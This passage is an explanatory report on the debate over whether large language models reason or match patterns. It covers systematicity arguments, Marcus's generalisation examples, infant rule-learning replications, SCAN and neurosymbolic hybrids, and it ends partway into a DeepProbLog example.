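# Do large language models reason or match patterns? The dispute over neurosymbolic AI and the claim that reasoning was a barrier

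## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write essays, answer exam questions and work through mathematical problems. Cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the models reason when they do this or only match patterns in the text they learned from. This dispute is entangled with an older one about whether any machine that reasons must contain symbols and explicit rules like those of algebra and ordinary software. The older dispute took shape in the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny, and people in the current debate still use much of its vocabulary.

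### Networks, tokens and symbols

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random ones, compares the network's output with the desired output for one example after another, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, of which a modern model has billions, and no single weight can be read as an instruction.

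A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In an example from Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2025), a good model given "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy" assigns a high probability to "dog". To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again with the same weights. The network can only process text up to some maximum length. Companies usually train their models further to follow instructions or solve problems. This changes the weights, but the model still produces text one token at a time.

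A symbol here is a mark that a system handles by its form, regardless of what it stands for. A rule specifies what to do with symbols of a given form. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example with invented words: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. We can draw this conclusion without knowing what a squirgle is, because the rule has placeholders (if all A are B, and c is an A, then c is B). Putting "squirgle" for A, "splonky" for B and "Gilfred" for c is called variable binding. Variable binding also lets y = x + 2 work for numbers nobody has tried, and ordinary computer programs do it all the time.

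Tokens are symbols too, so a language model's input and output are both symbolic. The two sides disagree about the processing in between, where an engineer inspecting the model finds only numbers. A neurosymbolic system adds symbol manipulation to a neural network, either within that processing or alongside it. For example, the network might suggest the steps of a proof while a conventional program checks them.

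### Two questions, four positions

The two sides disagree about whether large language models reason and whether they need symbolic parts to do so. People often treat these as one question, perhaps because the best-known critic, Gary Marcus, answers them together. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that generative AI works for pattern recognition but fails at formal reasoning, and proposed integrating neural networks with classical, rule-based AI. He expects even this combination to fall short of a system that can watch how something works and build a structured model of it.

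Rothschild, a philosopher, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models reason about a wide range of subjects in ways that go beyond memorisation, and that their success vindicates neural networks as a kind of computing. Rothschild credits much of this success to a symbolic system, but that system is natural language, which the network learns from its training text, so no separate logic engine has to be added.

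One can also consistently hold that the models reason and that reasoning requires symbols. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1988 that a network might implement a symbolic architecture at a higher level of description, much as a chip's transistors implement a spreadsheet. Someone who accepts this idea can say that the models reason because training has built variables and rules out of their weights. Symbolic parts would then be necessary for reasoning, but engineers would not have to add them by hand.

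The remaining position is that the models do not reason, but not because they lack symbols. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, calls them statistical pattern matchers rather than genuine reasoners, and plans to study this by training small networks on artificial data with a controlled logical structure. Someone who agrees with Højer could consistently hold that better data or a different network design would enable the models to reason.

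The word "need" is ambiguous in this dispute. Saying that a language model needs symbolic parts can mean that they make the system cheaper or more reliable, or that reasoning is impossible without them. The second claim is stronger, but people often treat evidence for the first as evidence for it. For example, a calculator helps a language model with sums, but it also helps a mathematician, and that doesn't show that the mathematician cannot reason without one.

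Several other researchers come up later in this report. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likened the faith in symbols to the nineteenth-century belief in a luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists wrongly thought light needed to travel through. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb are computer scientists who have spent decades joining logic to neural networks. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, a way of getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) quotes their caveat that "this does not answer whether the neural network is actually reasoning". The psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, doubt the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching because they think people also do much of their everyday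 reasoning by matching patterns.

### What would count as reasoning?

Huang and Chang describe reasoning as logical and systematic thinking that uses evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion. This includes deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and looser kinds, such as inferring that a radiator is leaking because the car will not start and there is a puddle under the engine. They add that there is no clear definition of reasoning for language models. People in the dispute apply at least three different standards, so the same machine can pass some and fail others.

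The most lenient standard is problem-solving, by which a system reasons if it solves new problems that take several steps. The problems have to be new because a system could otherwise solve them from memory. They have to take several steps because, as *Talking About Large Language Models* points out, a single step of deduction is not enough to solve any nontrivial problem. Rothschild uses a similar standard, which requires reasonably good inferences that go beyond recall and are made regularly across many domains. The great advantage of the problem-solving standard is that one can test for it without looking inside the system.

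A stricter standard is procedural and requires the system to contain a general method and apply it whatever the subject matter. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes a precise version by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. On their view, a step from one mental state to another is an inference when a formal rule in the system's architecture links the two states by their structure and nothing else intervenes. An inference can therefore follow a bad rule, such as one that leads from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". The system may also have a rule but misapply it most of the time, so frequent mistakes do not prove that the rule is absent.

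Højer proposes measuring how closely a model's behaviour follows rules. If t is a change that preserves the logic of a text x, such as swapping one name for another, the model is approximately invariant when its predictions for x and t(x) differ by no more than a small ε. Højer measures this difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any set of tokens. For a rule of inference, the model should give the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the premises are in the text. Højer denies that small values of ε and δ would amount to reasoning. They would show that the predictions are stable, but the training rewards likely continuations and does not enforce logic.

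Højer's case rests partly on describing a model as a fixed map from texts to probabilities. This description proves little, because it also fits a program that carries out long multiplication and prints one digit at a time, with all of the probability on a single digit at each step.

The third standard is that the system must reach its answer because of the reasons it gives. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes a flawless derivation above it fails this standard. The weak form requires only that the written steps affect the answer. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that the philosopher Paul Boghossian also requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. A pocket calculator solves new sums in several steps by a general procedure, but few people would say that it treats one thing as a reason for another.

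### What would count as pattern matching?

"Pattern matching" has at least as wide a range of meanings. In the weakest sense, the system has seen the question before and recalls the stored answer. In a stronger sense, it interpolates between similar cases. For example, it classifies a new animal as a dog because the most similar animals in memory were dogs. In the strongest sense, it applies an abstract pattern to new material, such as "if it barks and has fur, it is a dog." The pattern leaves out most of the detail, so it covers anything that fits, even something unlike any stored case in every other respect.

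Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, sort ways of matching a new item to a stored one by whether the match must be strict or may be partial, and by whether the stored item is more abstract than the new one. In their scheme, strict matching with no abstraction is a "memory bank", partial matching to equally specific cases is similarity, and strict matching to something more abstract is applying a rule. So a critic who says that a model only matches patterns says very little without specifying which kind of matching they mean.

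Some philosophers would count even interpolation as reasoning. Cameron Buckner, whom Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association. In his view, lions that have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack are already inferring when they judge a new giraffe by its likeness to earlier ones. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inference from association. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, only associate, because the ways to change a model's transitions between thoughts are ways to change associations, not inferences.

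It is hard to tell an abstract pattern from a rule by observing behaviour, partly for reasons of principle. Hahn and Chater distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes. A motorist who stops at a red light knows the traffic rule and stops because of it. Planets do not move by applying Newton's laws, even though the laws describe their motion very well. Hahn and Chater also give a case in which three mechanisms agree on every answer: an explicit rule that puts an animal in a category if it has at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body and spots), a comparison with a prototype, and a single-layer network.

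Philosophers have a more radical version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's example of someone who has never added numbers larger than 57. All of this person's past answers fit addition, but they fit "quaddition" equally well. Quaddition gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5, so the answer for 68 and 57 is 5. More sums would rule out quaddition, but any finite set of answers fits infinitely many other rules. The puzzle applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot show that machines in particular lack rules.

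Behaviour is still evidence of whether a system reasons or matches patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan expect a pattern matcher to respond to the whole content of a problem, including details that shouldn't matter. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The answer is the same if the problem replaces Chicago with a painting, but a painting suggests a room, where people rarely think in compass directions, so a pattern matcher may get the answer wrong. They grant that such errors are not decisive, because a system can have an abstract ability and express it unevenly, and a system without one can look consistent. Hahn and Chater add that mechanisms that give identical answers may differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify and how they behave under noise.

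The choice between rules and similarity may also suit networks poorly. Hahn and Chater put standard networks in neither category, because these networks pass numbers through weights and store neither rules nor past cases to compare with the input. They would also deny that a system follows a rule of inference that is only built into its workings, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would accept that it does. Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, rejects the distinction as misconceived and would keep the word "rule" for explicit beliefs that people can share and use to justify what they do.

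### An example: multiplying four-digit numbers

Arithmetic makes these differences easier to see. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, which give 9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million ordered pairs to multiply. One such product is 4,738 × 6,291 = 29,806,758.

A lookup table stores pairs of four-digit numbers and their products. If it holds ten million pairs, picked at random, it gives the right product for about one question in eight and nothing for the rest. An easy product such as 2,000 × 3,000 is as likely to be missing as 4,738 × 6,291. A table that falls back on the nearest stored pair is interpolating. If it had stored 4,738 × 6,290, it could answer the second question with 29,802,020, which is close but wrong. A table of all 81 million pairs would get every four-digit question right but fail on five-digit numbers. Marcus has this sort of contrast in mind when he tells Hoffmann that "approximating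 a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

Rough heuristics fail differently. Rounding 4,738 × 6,291 to 4,700 × 6,300 gives 29,610,000, so the answer probably has eight digits and begins with 29. It ends in 8 because 8 × 1 is 8. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* why the ends of a product are easier to work out than the middle. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the leading digits narrow down the first, while the middle digits depend on many partial products and carries. Here the thousands digit depends on 8×6, 3×2, 7×9 and 4×1, which add up to 121. Adding the 5 carried from the hundreds makes 126, so one writes 6 and carries 12. A system with only the heuristics might answer 29,613,428, which has the right length and the right digits at each end but the wrong ones in the middle.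 It would still get 4,000 × 6,000 right.

Long multiplication works through every digit:

- 4,738 × 1 = 4,738
- 4,738 × 90 = 426,420
- 4,738 × 200 = 947,600
- 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000

The four lines add up to 29,806,758. A system that follows the method without error gets every pair right, familiar or not, up to the length its memory can hold. One that makes occasional errors gets worse as the numbers grow longer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) gives the chance of a correct answer as (1 − p)^N, if each of N elementary steps fails independently with probability p. Two four-digit numbers require 16 products of single digits. With a 1 per cent chance of error in each, and ignoring the additions, the answer is right about 85 per cent of the time. Eight-digit numbers require 64 such products, and the figure drops to about 53 per cent. The errors are still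 recognisable from the answer, since taking 7 × 9 to be 56, for example, makes it exactly 7,000 too small.

We should therefore expect accuracy to fall on longer numbers whether a model uses rough heuristics or makes occasional mistakes in a sound procedure. The errors are more informative than the score. Even so, there is no sharp line between heuristics and a general procedure. An estimate that is always within 5,000 of the true product, combined with an exact method for the last four digits, determines the whole answer, so the two heuristics together form a general procedure for multiplication.

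## Why did critics hold that neural networks could not reason?

Critics first made this argument in the 1980s, against neural-network theories of the human mind. Marcus later turned it into a claim about how networks learn, which researchers could test by training small networks on artificial tasks. Once large language models arrived, he could also test it by asking them questions in English.

### The argument from systematicity

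In the mid-1980s, a group of psychologists around David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed neural networks as models of human thought. Their approach went by the name of connectionism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked it in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observe that no native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might have exactly this sort of gap, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property that speakers have and phrase-book learners lack systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

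1. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer it from "P and Q".
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why this is so, and it is not enough for the theory to permit it.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, and mental processes respond to the way the parts fit together, systematicity follows. The two thoughts about John have the same parts in a different arrangement.
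4. In a connectionist network, the unit that stands for one thought has no parts in common with the unit that stands for another. The network can therefore have either without the other.
5. Nobody knows of any other mechanism that makes thought systematic throughout.

They conclude that the mind works on structured symbols, at least at the level at which it represents the world.

The fourth premise allows for systematic networks. One could choose to build only networks that have a unit for "b is above a" whenever they have one for "a is above b". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this, but ask how nature comes to produce only such networks. The architecture equally allows a mind whose ability to draw conclusions depends on something irrelevant to logic, such as the day it acquired the premises.

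Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that simple units can be wired together into any computer. This leads to a dilemma, which Fodor and McLaughlin state explicitly in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991). Connectionists who cannot explain systematicity have no adequate theory of cognition, but if they explain it by processes that respond to the parts of a representation, their network is only the machinery that runs a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to modelling rocks as molecules, which nobody considers a new theory of geology that does away with rocks.

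The second half of the dilemma is a problem for a psychologist who wants to replace symbols, but not for an engineer who wants a machine that reasons. Even if the argument is sound, a neural network could reason as long as training had built something like symbols out of its weights.

The premises are also not equally well supported. For the first, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage where they treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects, but for animals they say only that "we're prepared to bet". The third overstates what symbol systems explain. A programmer can easily write a grammar in which "John" may be a subject but never an object, so symbols guarantee systematicity only if the rules are general, and that generality then needs explaining. The fifth describes only what people had invented by 1988.

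### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky challenged the fourth premise. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, shows how patterns of activity in a network can have parts. A structure has roles, such as "first letter" or "the one who loves", and each role has a filler. Every role and every filler gets its own vector, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result is the tensor product, f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

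s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For example, the string "aba" becomes a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ + a ⊗ r₃, where r₁ is the role of first letter, and so on.

If John is (1, 0) and the girl is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1), whoever loves whom. Assigning roles distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). For "John loves the girl", John ⊗ lover is (1, 1, 0, 0) and girl ⊗ beloved is (0, 0, 1, −1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, −1). "The girl loves John" gives (1, −1, 1, 1), a different pattern over the same four units. To recover the lover from either pattern, one multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover role, (1, 1), adds within the pair and halves the result. The first pattern gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is the girl.

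A network that can hold one of these thoughts can therefore hold the other. Smolensky wanted the network to process them by applying many soft constraints to the pattern at once. He did not want it to run a conventional program, because a network that merely implements a symbolic system would be "just as brittle" as that system.

Fodor and McLaughlin deny that this avoids the dilemma. A written sentence about John contains the word "John", but the vector for John does not appear in (1, 1, 1, −1), so on their view it cannot cause anything. This objection seems weak, because recovering the vector for John takes only multiplication and addition, which every layer of a network performs. A later layer can therefore easily behave differently depending on who the lover is.

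In practice, nested structures also require many units. If fillers have n numbers and roles have m, a part at depth d takes up n × m^d units, or 100,000 when n = 100, m = 10 and d = 3. Smolensky also chose the roles and the binding scheme by hand, and he conceded that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough for a network to find such representations by itself.

### Why a network turned 1111 into 1110

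Marcus concentrated on learning. According to *How to Build Marcus’s Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026), Marcus argues in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that a mind needs operations over variables, representations that can contain other representations, and a distinction between individuals and kinds. His best-known example concerns variables and appears in the book's chapter *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003). He gives four training examples, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, in which the correct output is the same as the input, and asks what the output should be for 1111.

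The people Marcus asked said 1111. A network he trained on numbers ending in 0 generally returned 1110. It was a multilayer perceptron, in which each layer of units feeds the next, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Both answers fit the examples, because every example ended in 0.

The reason lies in the training method, backpropagation, which changes the weight from unit i to unit j by

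Δwⱼᵢ = η × δⱼ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i, δⱼ measures how far and in which direction unit j should move to reduce the error, and η is a small constant. The fourth input is 0 in every example, so every change to the weights leading out of it is η × δⱼ × 0 = 0, and these weights stay at their random starting values. The correct fourth output is also always 0, so every update to the weights leading into it pushes that output down.

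Suppose there is no middle layer, every output is 0.5, η is 0.1 and δ is the correct value minus the output. For the example 1110, the first output should be 1, so its δ is 0.5, and its weights from the first three inputs each rise by 0.05. The fourth output should be 0, so its δ is −0.5, and its weights from the same three inputs each fall by 0.05. The calculation for the fourth output uses nothing that the first three outputs are learning. A middle layer lets the outputs influence one another indirectly, but each output must still learn its own weights from that layer, and Marcus found that the network still failed.

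Marcus anticipated the objection that a network can't be expected to handle a digit absent from its training, so he tested a second network. An extra input set whether this network copied a number or inverted it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. Although the inversion training included numbers ending in 1, the network still could not copy 1111. It had learned to copy each digit separately, and its training included no examples of copying a final 1.

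Marcus doesn't regard this as a malfunction, since a final 1 has zero probability given the examples. But it is a problem for anyone who offers such a network as a model of people, who can copy new items after a few examples. He found the same limitation in a well-known network that predicts the next word of a sentence. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

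Several designs avoid this failure. The simplest has one input unit for the whole number and one output unit. When trained on 10, 4, 14 and 0, it settles on a weight of 1 and then correctly copies 15. Such a network can learn little else, and it cannot learn which telephone number belongs to which name. Marcus does not count it as a counterexample, because the unit is in effect a variable and its activity is the value. Other designs store values in registers, as computers do, or make the units for a variable and its value fire in rhythm with each other. Keith Holyoak and John Hummel built a system that uses rhythmic firing and passes the copying test.

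Sharing weights also helps. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text. If it learns to copy a 1 in the first position, it uses those same weights in the fourth. It can still learn to treat the fourth digit as a special case, because it also receives information about position, but it does not have to learn copying from scratch there.

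Later researchers have mostly treated the example as a question about what a learner assumes before it sees any data. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) treats it as a problem of inductive bias, the technical name for such assumptions. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) considers a learner that must judge words containing Y and Z, letters absent from its training. Whether it can tell such words apart depends on how the programmer encodes the letters and on the training procedure. Both points agree with Marcus's own conclusion, which is narrower than commonly thought. He rejects the claim that multilayer perceptrons "cannot represent rules". He argues that they can copy anything with the right weights, but that backpropagation will not find those weights from examples that leave a digit out.

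### Do infants learn rules?

This argument assumes that people can generalise freely from limited examples, and Marcus and three colleagues tested whether infants can. In their experiment, published in *Science* in 1999, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesiser. Some infants heard sixteen sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", while others heard the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti". All of them then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards a flashing light beside the loudspeaker, expecting infants to look longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

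Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the pattern was new, and on average they listened about 40 per cent longer. A second experiment removed a clue in the consonants, and again fifteen of sixteen looked longer. The third compared AAB with ABB, so infants could not succeed just by noticing an immediate repetition, and all sixteen looked longer when the pattern was new. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, give the effect sizes as 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations, which are very large for infant research.

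Every test syllable was new, so knowing which syllables tend to follow one another did not help. Marcus showed that the word-predicting network failed the task for the same reason it failed with "blicket". Within a year, other researchers had proposed at least nine models of the results. Marcus replied that he had never argued against all neural networks. He said the important question was whether a successful model contained variables, which its designers did not always acknowledge.

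Later studies have cast doubt on the results. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. Visser and colleagues report its average effect as 0.25, far below the original figures, and there were signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original study as closely as possible, using the same recordings with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked equally long at both patterns.

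Visser and colleagues ran a much larger test in 30 laboratories, with new syllables and infants aged five to twelve months. They tested 839 infants and included 650 in the analysis. They found strong evidence of no effect, and neither age nor the number of languages an infant heard made a difference. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning.

Looking times are an indirect measure, so infants may have an ability that this method misses. But the 1999 experiment is no longer good evidence that people have a rule-learning mechanism before they have much experience. Marcus's comparison with adults still holds, because adults do answer 1111. If the ability appears only after years of practice, though, people may acquire it by training too, and a network that needs a lot of training seems less different from them.

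### SCAN and its sequel

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested larger networks for systematicity with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands that they introduced in the paper. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and has to write out the actions, in this case WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the best accuracy they reported for three of these splits.

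| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The remaining 20 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Length | Those that take up to 22 actions | Those that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 per cent |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combination with other words | 1.2 per cent |

A person who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately dax twice. These networks were trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" and could carry out "jump", yet they nearly always failed at "jump twice". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to a real bias in the training set, where "jump" occurs only alone. The last digit in Marcus's example is a similar case. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead, accuracy was about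 90 per cent, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in the output for many other commands, such as "walk left".

Researchers dispute how much SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a network can do well on it without generalising strongly. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), on the other hand, tested networks on familiar words in new combinations, such as "jump around right", and found that they generalised considerably better, though still not systematically. Results also depend on the network's design. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but the convolutional networks' mistakes were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. An architecture that handles word order and word meaning separately also improved the results substantially.

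Lake and Baroni themselves produced the most striking success, in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They used a standard transformer and changed only its training. The network worked through a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented words and rules, rather than learning one language. In each task it saw a few examples, such as a made-up word paired with a coloured circle, and had to respond to new combinations. The meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them was useless. The network had to work out what the words meant from the examples and then combine those meanings.

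On new tasks of this kind, the network gave the answer the rules require about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for human volunteers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as assuming that each word stands for exactly one symbol. With similar training, its error rate fell below 1 per cent on the "jump" split of SCAN, but it still failed completely on the length split.

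This is a serious problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn's fifth premise, since the network shows a good deal of systematicity even though no engineer gave it symbolic parts. They could answer that training built a symbol system inside the network, and the test scores don't rule that out. A critic can also point out that Lake and Baroni designed the training tasks to reward exactly this skill, which ordinary text may not do. The failure on longer commands suggests that the network learned to combine parts in the ways its tasks required, but did not learn a rule that works at any length.

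### Marcus on deep learning and GPT-3

By 2018, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, dominated AI research. Marcus responded with *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which lists ten problems. As *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises them, deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers poorly to situations even slightly different from those in training and has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure. It also struggles with open-ended inference, makes little use of prior knowledge and cannot inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Marcus qualifies most of the items with "thus far", so they describe the systems of 2018 rather than a permanent limit on neural networks.

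Marcus soon found new examples in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that continued any text it was given. He gave it the beginnings of short stories to finish. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 placed the clothes at the person's mother's house. The continuations were grammatical and on topic, and Marcus took this as a sign that GPT-2 had learned how words go together without forming any model of the situation.

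Its successor, GPT-3, appeared in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested it that summer and published the results in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher who had it, ran their 157 prompts. Marcus and Davis sorted the failures into errors of biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, errors in keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person died.

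The tests were designed to find weak points, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 would go wrong in ordinary use. Some failures could also be due to the format, since a model trained to continue text may have learned from stories that a character who sniffs a drink suspiciously is about to die. The tests do show that GPT-3 could write fluently and still draw unsound inferences, and that a hundredfold increase in size had not removed the problem. They cannot show whether GPT-3 lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and failed to use it. Marcus returned to the subject in essays in 2022, and others retested his examples on newer models.

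In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed a hybrid of networks and rules that would start with substantial knowledge of the world and reason over explicit models of what is going on. He argued that larger networks and more data would not by themselves produce reliable reasoning. He still considered deep learning a useful tool that needed supplementing, and he accepted that networks could implement symbols, having described several in 2001 that would. Later models can be evidence against his claim about scale, but not against Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because under the dilemma any successful network can be counted as an implementation of a symbol system.

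### Which of these failures remain?

As in the 1110 example, a network still learns nothing about the weights leading out of an input that is always zero. Large language models nevertheless copy unfamiliar strings easily because they break them into familiar tokens. But in 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that GPT-3 models could not repeat on request. The likely cause is that these tokens had hardly ever appeared in the training text, so training had barely adjusted the weights that represent them.

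In another of Marcus's examples from 2001, a network that learns that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon has no way to infer that Moon is the sibling of Dweezil. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a similar failure in language models and named it the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Models can make the reversal when the fact is in the prompt, so the gap lies in how training stores facts and doesn't show that the model cannot follow the inference. It is still the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have.

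In 2022, researchers at Google solved nearly all of SCAN, including the length split, by prompting a language model to break each command into smaller ones. Current models also answer the questions about the frogs and the dry cleaner correctly. Of the problems listed in 2018, the need for data has most clearly persisted. Companies train language models on trillions of words, many thousands of times what a child hears. The models are also still hard to interpret, although researchers can now trace some of the steps inside them.

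## What is a neurosymbolic system, and what are the symbols meant to fix?

Marcus's 2020 proposal to join networks with rules was one version of an old idea. Researchers have built such hybrids since the 1990s, and the systems differ so much that readers can learn little about one from the word "neurosymbolic" alone. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts connect.

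| How the parts connect | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | GPT-3, which turns text into more text |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, a Go program whose tree search uses networks to suggest moves and estimate who is ahead |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a program reasons over them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which picks out the objects in a picture and runs a short program to answer a question about them |
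| A symbolic program produces a network's training data | Guillaume Lample and François Charton's network, which learned to integrate functions from examples made with computer algebra |
| Logical rules shape a network's structure or training | Logic Tensor Networks, in which outputs that break a rule count as errors during training |
| A network has a symbolic reasoner inside it | Mostly a goal in 2020, though a language model that calls a calculator in mid-answer comes close |

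The first type includes every large language model. If it counts as neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs to be neurosymbolic is trivially true. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, excludes it because he thinks a system needs more than symbols as input and output, or a network written in a programming language. He defines the field by a cycle in which one algorithm translates rules into a network and another extracts rules from the network after training. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, are more permissive. They include any framework that supports networks with reasoning mechanisms, but leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

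### What symbols are supposed to add

The main attraction is a rule that holds for any value. In an example from d’Avila Garcez, one network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller, and another learns which of two handwritten digits is greater. Both relations obey the same rule:

for all X, Y and Z, if X > Y and Y > Z, then X > Z

Once an algorithm has extracted this rule, a program can apply it to towers and numbers far larger than any in the training data.

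Exact rules also stop errors from building up over several steps. Naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition" takes two steps, the first of which is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder. As with long multiplication, a network that sometimes gets a step wrong becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows. Applying logical rules exactly adds no errors, but this guarantee covers only the steps between the premises and the conclusion. If the network has misread a 4 as a 9, the mistake carries through to the conclusion. The extracted rule may also be wrong. d'Avila Garcez would measure its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network, but a rule can match the network perfectly and still be false because the network itself is wrong.

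Another argument is that symbols let a system use what people already know. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus points out that much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to technology, exists mainly in symbolic form, and calls it foolhardy to relearn everything from scratch. This is a good argument against a network that learns only from pixels or game scores, but a weaker one against a language model, because most recipes and histories are written in the ordinary language that the model learns from.

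Symbols are also supposed to make a system's steps checkable. Engineers can prove that a microprocessor design meets its specification, but nobody can do this for large neural networks in general. Belle and Marcus note that a network spreads probability over possible outcomes and may therefore predict one that violates a constraint, which matters when safety depends on that constraint. A system that starts with a rule also doesn't have to learn it from examples, so it should need less data.

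### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows how a neural network and a logic program can learn together. In one task, the system adds two handwritten digits shown in pictures. Its training examples are labeled with the sum of each pair but not with the individual digits.

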